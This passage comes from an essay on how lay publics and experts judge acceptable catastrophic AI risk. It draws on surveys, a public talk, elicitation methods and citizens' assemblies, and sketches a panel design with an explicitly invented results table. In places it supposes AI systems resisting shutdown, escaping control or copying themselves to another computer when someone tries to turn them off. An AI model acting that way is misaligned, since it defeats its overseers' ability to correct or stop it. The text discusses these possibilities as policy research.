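It isn't clear how far these findings apply to AI. Lennart Sjöberg, who also doubted the evidence that experts and laypeople see risk differently, objected that worldviews explain only a small part of the variation in how people perceive risks. For now, Americans are also less divided over AI than over guns or the climate, since majorities of both parties told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. If one party adopts AI safety as its cause, views on AI may well follow the pattern that Kahan found with guns.

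### How cultural cognition threatens separability

Kahan's account defends the public against the charge of stupidity, but it weakens the argument for lay competence, which depends on experts supplying the facts and laypeople supplying the values. Kahan and Braman say that culture is "prior to facts" in the sense that people's beliefs about what a policy will do derive from their worldviews. If people's values determine which facts they believe, the two can't be supplied separately.

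Suppose a union organiser thinks that AI will probably escape human control, partly because she despises the men who run the AI companies. She tells an interviewer that no chance above one in a billion is acceptable. Officials then show her good evidence that the systems are much easier to control than she had thought, and she believes them. If she relaxes her limit, the old one rested on a mistake. If she keeps it, her objection may be to the power of a few rich men, and a safer system would leave them just as powerful. A tax or a breakup of the companies would then address her complaint better than any limit on risk.

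Cultural cognition predicts a third outcome, in which she doesn't believe the officials. Then they can't tell which of these two people she is. If they combine her estimate of the danger with her limit, they may also count her dislike of the companies twice, because it has raised her estimate and lowered her limit.

Kahan and Braman say that people with different outlooks can accept the same evidence if it comes in a form that doesn't threaten their commitments. An individualist might take a warning about AI more seriously if it came from an entrepreneur who proposed insurance instead of a new agency. That could help people agree on the facts. It would do less to show what limit the organiser would have set if she had never disliked the companies, and that question may have no answer.

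### AI experts and the off switch

Factual mistakes about AI might be limited to laypeople. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, and roughly a tenth worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, including that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and said how well they knew several technical ideas.

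Overall, 35% of respondents agreed that people could always turn AIs off. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. There was a similar but smaller gap on whether future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Of those familiar with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that a capable system will pursue certain subgoals, such as preserving itself, whatever its final goal), 29% agreed, compared with 41% of the others.

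Field suggests that some doubts about AI risk come from unfamiliarity with the safety literature more than from disagreement with it. The survey can't show whether this is true, because people who already worry about losing control of AI are more likely to read about scalable oversight, so their worry could explain their knowledge. The numbers are also small. Only 23% of participants, about 26 people, knew the term well or fairly well, and 15% of that group is four people. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship during which Field did the work, and only a tenth of the people who received the survey answered it.

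The survey shows that people can be very good at building AI without having studied whether humans could control a much more capable system. More than 60% of participants had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Fischhoff wrote of risk debates in general that even the most accomplished scientists are laypeople outside their own training. Many AI experts seem to be laypeople on the question of the off switch.

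Field also found that beliefs clustered. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the catastrophic risks were overstated and to want advanced AI sooner, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent wanted it later. These clusters only partly resemble Kahan's bundles. A belief about guns gives nobody a reason to hold a belief about the climate, but someone who thinks she can always switch a machine off has a good reason to worry about it less, so Field's experts may simply have been consistent.

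Their beliefs were also hard to shift. Each participant read one of four passages, which ranged from Stuart Russell's summary of the dangers to a magazine article that mentioned no catastrophe. Concern rose slightly, but too little to show that the reading had any effect.

### Whether knowing more about AI makes it seem safer

Both sides of the AI debate sometimes suggest that the public would agree with them if it understood the technology. Researchers have compared people's knowledge of AI with how risky they think it is, and the results are mixed.

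Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, surveyed a representative panel of 3,915 Dutch people. Those who were more familiar with technologies such as ChatGPT, deepfakes and algorithms thought automated decisions in health care would be more helpful, but also slightly riskier. People who used chatbots for health questions thought automated decisions were less risky. AI literacy, which included skills such as recognising when a website uses AI to tailor its content, had no clear relationship with perceived risk. The effects were small. People who were one standard deviation more familiar with AI rated the risk about a tenth of a point higher on a seven-point scale.

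Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans whether the benefits of AI outweighed its risks in a tenant-landlord dispute. How much people thought they knew about AI did not predict their answers. Kieslich and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks. In the larger German survey by Brauner and colleagues, people more familiar with AI also saw less risk in it.

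Part of the confusion probably comes from the measures. Most of these researchers asked people to rate their own knowledge, which confident people will rate highly. People who know about AI may also know different things about it. Some have learned about dangers such as deepfakes, while others use a chatbot every day and have mostly seen it work. None of these surveys covered catastrophe, so they don't show whether a better-informed public would accept more or less catastrophic risk.

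This uncertainty makes it harder to separate people's values from their technical misunderstandings. A regulator could correct for ignorance if it always made people underrate the danger by the same amount, but nobody knows the direction or size of the error, so the regulator would have to find out what each person believed.

### An evening at Harvard

Giving people the facts would avoid the need for a correction, and one recent study shows how quickly a public talk can change what people believe. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about why advanced AI threatens human survival. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that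 about 180 people attended and 89 of them filled in the same survey before and after. The survey asked them to estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the band around 50% to the band around 70%. The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because the survey offered only seven bands and 61% of people chose the same one both times. The average, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

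Newcomers moved the most.

| How much people had heard about the topic before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after hearing only about an hour of argument. The figures for experts mean little because two of the ten account for the whole change.

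The audience chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, so it did not represent the public. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023, though the Harvard question differed by assuming that companies would proceed unimpeded. No comparison group heard a different talk, and Soares helped write the study of his own event. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey.

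Despite those limits, the study suggests that laypeople who are new to the subject will take their facts from whoever explains it to them first. The newcomers lost a misunderstanding that evening if Soares is right about the danger and acquired one if he is wrong, but they would have felt equally sure of themselves either way.

Kestin and Soares did not ask anyone for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept. That question would have tested separability, because under the formula a talk that only raises people's estimate of the danger should not change that limit. If the limit had changed, the talk must have changed either other beliefs, such as whether an escaped system could do permanent harm, or people's values. The closest survey item was a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%,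 but people can agree more strongly because they think extinction is likelier, without any change in their values.

### Asking people to suppose the facts

To keep people's factual beliefs out of their answers, an interviewer can stipulate the facts. For example, they might ask, "If the chance of catastrophe were 1%, and the system would cure most cancers, should the company release it?" People can answer this without knowing the real chance. If someone who thinks there is no danger and someone who thinks the chance is 50% still disagree about this case, their values are a likely reason.

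It works less well for the other facts. Those two assumptions leave out whether engineers could switch the system off and whether a rival would build it anyway. People will fill these gaps with their own assumptions and bring the mistakes back in. The interviewer could stipulate all four facts, but if each has three plausible versions, there are 81 combinations, which is more than anyone will answer questions about. Fischhoff also warns that a fully specified question may be so complex and unfamiliar that it overwhelms the respondent. So the interviewer has to choose between a simple question, which people will complete for themselves, and a complete one that they may not follow.

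People also don't always accept the assumptions an interviewer asks them to make. If asked to suppose the chance is 1%, the union organiser may think that sounds like a company's claim and answer as though the chance were 20%. A follow-up question will reveal this only if she knows what she was assuming.

A subtler difficulty is that learning facts can change what a person values. Fischhoff notes that people learn from what they observe which issues are worth worrying about and which desires they can hope to fulfil, and that much of what they observe now comes to them through science. Even bad research can change people's values. He reports a claim that a poor evaluation of Head Start, an American programme for young children from poor families, did lasting damage to people's faith in social programmes. He also cites the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's worry that science can "anaesthetize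 moral feeling" by getting people to think about the unthinkable. A citizen who spends a weekend answering questions about a 1% chance of extinction, then 0.1%, then 0.01%, may come away believing that extinction can be traded off against other things, which she might not have believed before.

That change isn't necessarily a distortion, because she may have realised that she already accepts small risks of terrible things, as everyone does. But it means the interviewer can't treat her values as fixed while the facts vary.

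Even if the panel's conditional answers were perfect, a government would still have to decide which condition holds, and whoever chooses between the experts' figures may determine the outcome. The answers are still useful because they show which factual disputes affect the decision. If the panel would refuse the risk at every figure that a serious group of experts defends, the government doesn't need to wait for the experts to agree.

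### Principles that hold whatever the facts are

Another way around the problem is to look for judgments that would stay the same whichever side of a factual dispute turned out to be right, and laypeople do seem to have some. When Kieslich and colleagues asked Germans what might go wrong if AI settled a legal dispute, the most common answers were that it would make errors and, second, that it would lack a human element. The worry about errors should fade if AI becomes more accurate, but someone who wants a human to judge her case will still want one even if the AI is perfect. A legal dispute is very different from extinction, but some objections to catastrophic AI risk look similar, such as the objection that nobody asked the public.

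Some of these principles can satisfy people who disagree about the facts. For example, a rule could require a company to demonstrate that it can shut a system down before releasing it. Someone who thinks AIs are tools that can always be turned off should see little burden in the rule, since the demonstration ought to be easy. Someone who thinks AIs will resist being turned off has an obvious reason to want it. Field's two groups of experts could therefore both vote for the rule, even if each thought the other was badly confused.

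But people usually need facts to apply a principle, even one that holds whatever the facts are. Almost everybody agrees that a company should not risk people's lives without their consent. Someone who is sure that engineers can always turn a system off doesn't think the company is risking lives, so she will accept the principle and still approve the release. Her technical mistake leads her to the wrong decision without changing her values. The rule about shutting systems down has a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide what counts as a demonstration, and a test on today's system may prove little about a more capable one.

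Principles are also too imprecise to give a numerical limit. To turn "stricter than for a chemical plant" into a number, a citizen would need beliefs about how large the benefits are and who else might build the system, and she was trying to do without those beliefs.

### Whether it helps that experts err too

Defenders of the public often point out that experts make mistakes too. The toxicologists did when they judged chemicals by feeling, and some of Field's participants must have been wrong, since they disagreed about whether people can always turn AIs off.

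Even if false beliefs distort laypeople's limits on AI risk, Sunstein's supporters can't conclude from this that machine learning researchers should set the limit instead. A researcher who overrates the benefits tenfold will also reach a limit of 1 in 101 when her values imply 1 in 1,000.

As with the affect heuristic, though, experts' mistakes don't make lay judgments sounder. Experts, unlike the public, can also find and correct one another's factual mistakes. If evaluators discover that a system copies itself to another computer when someone tries to shut it down, researchers who expected the off switch to work can examine the result and change their minds. A layperson can't examine it and has to hear about it from an expert.

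Because laypeople get their facts from specialists under the fourth premise, they also take on the specialists' mistakes and the judgments about error that enter any estimate through inductive risk. If a citizens' panel hears only from AI researchers who have never studied the control of advanced systems, its members may hear that people can always turn AIs off, believe it, and set a risk limit ten times laxer than their values support. They could reason carefully from that claim and never notice the mistake.

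## Methods for eliciting informed judgments of acceptable risk

Most studies that found lay judgments of risk to depend on feelings, wording or mistaken beliefs tested people who answered quickly, alone and without help. Researchers have developed methods that give people more time, better information and others to debate with. If people judge better under those conditions, the evidence of poor judgment is a stronger reason to doubt polls than to doubt the public's competence.

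### Breaking a choice into parts

In 1993 Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed a way of valuing environmental damage that accepts that people construct their preferences. An interviewer would help people build a price in steps instead of asking for one straight away. Gregory and his colleagues compared this interviewer to an architect rather than an archaeologist, who would dig up a value that already existed.

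Structured value elicitation breaks a choice into objectives and trade-offs. Suppose an interviewer asks a nurse whether a company should release an AI system now, wait five years or never release it. He first asks what she cares about, and she names avoiding a catastrophe, curing diseases and giving the public a say. Analysts then score each option on each objective, from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best. Finally, the interviewer asks how much the difference between the worst and best options matters to her on each objective, and she divides 100 points among the objectives.

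| Objective | Her weight | Release now | Wait five years | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a catastrophe | 50 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Curing diseases | 30 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Giving the public a say | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted total | | 30 | 81 | 70 |

Finally, the interviewer asks whether the result surprises her, then varies the weights to see how it changes. Waiting beats never releasing unless avoiding a catastrophe matters to her more than three and a half times as much as the cures. She probably knows which side of that threshold she is on, even if she doesn't know whether her true weight is 50 or 60.

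This mainly addresses the objection that people judge by feeling. The nurse may dislike AI, but the cures have their own row, so she would notice if her dislike led her to ignore them. The evidence that the method works is weaker than the reasoning behind it. In 2001 Joseph Arvai, Gregory and Timothy McDaniels compared groups advising on a hydroelectric dam. Groups that started from their own objectives made better-informed decisions than groups that started from ready-made options, but this finding rests largely on what participants said about their own decisions.

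The results can also depend on how the interviewer asks the questions. In 1988 Martin Weber and two colleagues found that people give an objective more total weight when an analyst splits it in two. If the interviewer had listed "curing cancer" and "curing other diseases" separately, the nurse might have given them a total of 45 points, which would have strengthened the case for release without her learning anything new.

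### When listing harms and benefits changed almost nothing

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) tested one part of the method in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*. They asked about 200 people, nearly all long-term US residents, to each consider one of ten everyday uses of AI, such as an AI lawyer, an AI schoolteacher or a meal planner. Participants said whether the system should be developed, whether they would use it and how confident they were. They then wrote down whom it could help, how people could misuse it, what would happen if it failed, and what the world would gain and lose without it. After rating the size of each harm and benefit, they answered the original questions again.

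Mun and colleagues found "almost no effect". Across all ten uses, the clearest change was in people's willingness to use the system, weighted by their confidence, and even that was not statistically significant. The 20 people who considered an AI lifestyle coach became less favourable, as if about four of them had switched from yes to no. Those who considered an AI medical adviser became a little more confident in their answers. But with six measures for each of ten uses, about three of the 60 comparisons would look significant by chance. Mun and colleagues report four significant results, three of which concern the lifestyle coach.

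These people may have had settled judgments that already took the harms and benefits into account, so they learned nothing new from writing those down. The main survey of 197 other people gives this some support. When Mun and colleagues asked what would change their minds, nearly everyone could name something, so they probably had reasons for their views. Just over half of the answers mentioned how well the system worked. For example, one person said that a medical AI should not exist if it often missed the correct diagnosis.

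On the other reading, the treatment was too weak to change anyone's judgments. People listed only the harms and benefits that occurred to them, heard no new facts and met nobody who disagreed. They gave both sets of answers in one sitting and may have wanted to look consistent. With about 20 people for each use, the study could also have missed a moderate change. This second reading seems more likely because other treatments do change people's judgments.

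The newcomers in the Harvard audience, for example, raised their estimates of extinction risk after about an hour of argument, which is a much larger intervention than a few minutes of private list-making. Neither interpretation is easy to apply to catastrophe, because people have used chatbots and know what a teacher does, but hardly anyone has thought through how to weigh cures against the risk of extinction.

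The main survey also found views based on rules, which a table of weights would miss. About 30% of the explanations people gave for their views on an AI schoolteacher, the least acceptable of the ten uses, appealed to a rule, such as that children need human contact. Someone who objects to any gamble without consent is also applying a rule. Whatever weight she gives to consent, a large enough benefit would outweigh it in the table, so before asking her to divide up points, the interviewer has to ask whether any benefit could change her mind.

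### Analysts and affected people taking turns

The nurse's interviewer also wrote the list of options, which can shape the answer. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the National Academies proposed a remedy called the analytic-deliberative process. Officials, scientists and the people a hazard affects first agree on what the problem is, then decide which options and harms to consider and what information they need. Scientists carry out the analysis, and everyone discusses whether it answers the question they asked. If it doesn't, they change the question.

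A dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, shows why the order matters. Chester was a poor, mostly African American city of about 40,000 people with two oil refineries, a rubbish incinerator and several contaminated waste sites. When a company wanted to build a plant to clean polluted soil, the state's environmental agency proposed to estimate only the extra risk from that plant. Residents objected that the city already bore more than its share of pollution. The federal agency's regional office then agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole, including how the hazards might combine and how Chester compared with richer towns nearby.

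The residents noticed, without correcting anyone's toxicology, that a small addition might be unfair or dangerous on top of everything else, which a calculation for one plant could not show. An AI company that measures only the risk its model adds beyond that of models already on sale makes the same choice as the state agency. Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem in AI risk management.

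In the 1970s, analysts compared coal with nuclear power but left out the option of slowing the growth in demand for electricity. Deliberation at the start would probably have led them to include it, since critics of both fuels favored it.

In this process, scientists correct the public's factual mistakes and local people correct the scientists' assumptions. A 2008 review by the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, concluded that public participation usually improves the quality and legitimacy of environmental decisions when agencies do it well, but can make matters worse when they do it badly. Most of the evidence it reviewed comes from disputes with a definite set of neighbours. An AI catastrophe would affect everyone, so it is much harder to say who should take part.

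### Finding out what people already believe

*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes the mental models approach, a method for finding lay beliefs that scientists don't know about and so can't correct. Researchers draw a diagram of how experts think a hazard arises and what controls it. They then interview laypeople, starting with open questions, and mark on the diagram what each person knows, doesn't know or has wrong. They use the results to write a briefing that fills the gaps and corrects the mistakes.

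The nurse believes engineers can always switch an AI system off, and the interviewer would discover this before she relied on it to set a limit. The briefing can correct a belief that experts agree is wrong, but when they disagree, as they do about this one, it has to explain the disagreement. Fischhoff warns that people who have heard only confident experts may mistake an honest statement of uncertainty for evasion, or conclude that one scientist's guess is as good as another's.

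A briefing also needs to be short. Fischhoff reports that the researcher Merz worked out which facts about neck artery surgery could change a rational patient's decision. Only a few of the many possible side effects made a practical difference. An AI briefing prepared the same way would probably leave out how neural networks learn and include the chance of catastrophe, the size of the benefits, and what rivals would do.

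### Assemblies and deliberative polls

Organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls choose people at random, usually adjusting the sample to resemble the population. Members read a briefing that is supposed to be balanced, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. An assembly then writes recommendations, while a deliberative poll gives its members the same questionnaire before and after the process. The better polls also survey a control group.

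There is fairly good evidence that discussion reduces the influence of wording if people hear more than one version of the question. In a 2004 study, the political scientist James Druckman gave people choices like the one about the disease that threatens 600 lives. The wording affected people's choices much less if they also read the opposite wording or discussed the problem with people who had read it. Discussion only with people who had read the same version reduced the effect far less.

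*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments. That is encouraging, but the results varied with the method used to judge which arguments were well reasoned.

Discussion can also make judgments worse. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, residents of a liberal city and a conservative one discussed climate policy and other disputed issues with their own neighbours, and the two cities' views ended further apart. In 2000 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman reported that about 500 mock juries setting punitive damages tended to award more than their median member had wanted beforehand, and that the juries' awards were even more erratic than individuals' figures. A panel that has to agree on a single probability of extinction could have the same trouble.

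### Public deliberations on AI since 2024

Several such exercises have addressed AI. The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, held workshops on public services, and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, held workshops on AI and the public good. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on a Colorado law, and the lab ran another with AI companies, its Industry-Wide Forum. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly organised by EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers an inquiry by the peace group Project Save the World.

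| Organiser | Date | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai@cam | September 2024 | 40 people in Liverpool and Cambridge | AI in policing, education, energy and health |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Final workshop March 2025 | Members of the public in several places | AI and the public good, including facial recognition and social care |
| Stanford | October 2025 | 202 Americans and 52 Coloradans, with control groups of 273 and 67 | Rules for algorithms that make decisions about work, health care and housing |
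| Stanford, with companies | November 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users |
| EPFL AI Center | November 2025 | 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland | AI in general |
| Project Save the World | From October 2025, for five weeks | Members who signed up | The risks of AI |

None of these organisers appears to have asked people what chance of a catastrophe they would tolerate. Even the inquiry into AI's risks produced proposals that begin with data centres' water and energy use, according to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026).

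Two exercises give the clearest evidence of how far people's views moved. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that discussion substantially changed participants' opinions on some questions in a poll about AI chatbots it ran for Meta. Members of the Swiss assembly said at the end that they saw AI more favourably than before. The EPFL AI Center mentions no comparison group, so the change might have come from what members learned, that month's news, or spending four days with friendly experts.

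The Swiss members heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre that organised the assembly, and discussed regulation and digital independence with two members of parliament. The centre's account of the programme mentions no session on extinction or loss of control, yet 63% of the 734 people who answered the centre's earlier survey were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's 20 proposals dealt with a federal AI office, job losses, labels for human work and cybercrime, though members asked in their preamble for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself.

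Members chose the five main issues themselves, so they may have decided that catastrophe mattered less than jobs, or they may have left it out because no speaker had given them anything to say about it. The published record doesn't show which.

### Who frames, who attends and who briefs

Organisers influence the result even when they are fair. The Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and also proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. In the earlier survey, 57% trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies, so the proposal may have been sincere. But members would probably have thought about research funding differently if a trade union had hosted them.

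Companies have narrower interests. Rob Sherman, a vice-president at Meta, praised Stanford's industry forum for helping firms develop products that respond to public opinion. That is a sensible aim for a company, but it leads to questions about how AI agents should behave rather than whether anyone should build a more dangerous system. Organisers also choose what to report. The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers drew up four main expectations from participants' comments, though they then developed them with participants in a final workshop.

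Landemore wants an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of AI companies and governments. A coalition met in Geneva in July 2026 to plan something similar, linked to the United Nations' talks on AI and a 2027 summit in the city, according to Connected by Data's *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent national assembly in Britain. Independence from the companies would remove one source of bias, but whoever writes the agenda could still introduce another.

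Another criticism is that a panel stops resembling the public as soon as its members learn about the subject. Organisers work hard to make panels representative beforehand, with limited success. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 177 offered to attend. These volunteers were more likely than the survey's other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right, though the final selection partly corrected this. The 40 members then received four days of briefings, which the other people contacted did not. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that a government that follows such a panel asks everyone else to defer blindly to people who no longer think as they do. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) considers whether automated discussion could spread the benefits of deliberation to many more voters. Until that happens, a panel's published reasons are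 probably more useful than its verdict, because people who were absent can read the reasons and disagree.

Briefings matter most when the topic is AI, because members have so little experience of it. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans to select the written principles that AI models must follow to win federal contracts. Members would first train for three months, using materials compiled by experts in government and industry. Three months is generous, but if those experts all assumed that companies will keep building more powerful systems, members would learn to choose among principles for such systems and might never ask whether to build them. An obvious remedy is to have opposing experts write separate briefings and to let members call their own witnesses.

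### An elicitation for catastrophic AI risk

People who write about AI risk limits often want the public involved but seldom say how. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends setting limits through deliberation among many interested groups. Ziosi and colleagues include affected members of the public among those who should help define acceptable risk, but not among those who should work out how to trade off competing objectives, which is where values matter most. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had consulted the public or regulators about tolerable risk, and gave at least one company zero.

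A government could do better by combining the methods. For example, it could recruit two panels of 100 people by lot and assign them to separate organisers, to see whether the choice of organiser affects the panels' judgments. Interviewers would first ask members what they believe about off switches, the benefits of AI and rival developers, and experts with opposing views would write the briefings.

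Before anyone mentions a number, each member writes down the principles they think any company should follow, such as proving it can shut a system down. They also say whether any benefit could justify breaking those principles. Members discuss their principles in mixed groups and then revise them alone.

Next, each member ranks a dam, a chemical plant, a nuclear reactor, a virus laboratory and an AI system by how strict the rules for each should be, and explains the order. Organisers have to be careful because, as Fischhoff notes, people resent risk comparisons from a technology's promoters. He adds that a well-known guide to such comparisons carries repeated warnings, in capital letters, that using its data could severely damage the user's credibility. Promoters usually want to show that people who accept one risk must accept another, though the benefits may be quite different. Members who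 draw the comparisons themselves, and can say why two hazards differ, are less exposed to this kind of argument.

Finally, members say whether they would allow a release under stated conditions. The invented results below are for a system that would cure most cancers.

| Yearly chance that it kills everyone | Would allow it if no rival would build it | Would allow it if a rival would build it next year |
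|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 22% | 35% |
| 1 in a million | 56% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 71% | 74% |

Organisers would show the highest chance first to half of each panel and the lowest chance first to the other half. If the order changes the answers for one in a million but not for one in 10,000, only the refusal of one in 10,000 is reliable. They would also repeat the questions a month later to test whether the answers are reliable. The 26% who refuse even one in 100 million may hold a rule against any such gamble. The organisers should check this against the principles those respondents wrote down and report them as a separate group.

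With these results, a government would know that most members refuse a one in 10,000 chance whether or not a rival exists. That would be enough to refuse a system with a yearly risk near 1% without first working out what any rival would do.

The panels could narrow the majority's limit no further than between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Asking them to agree on one figure might only add to the uncertainty, given how erratic the mock juries' numbers were. The panels also could not determine which row of the table describes the real world.

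Even a perfectly run panel would not provide consent, because 44% of its members would still refuse a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe if there were no rival.

Panels are also slow, while a company may have to decide about a dangerous system within days. *what an ai citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly set the bounds of emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether officials kept to them. That would suit most incidents, but nobody could hold the review after an extinction, so for that risk the panel would have to rely on officials to respect the bounds.
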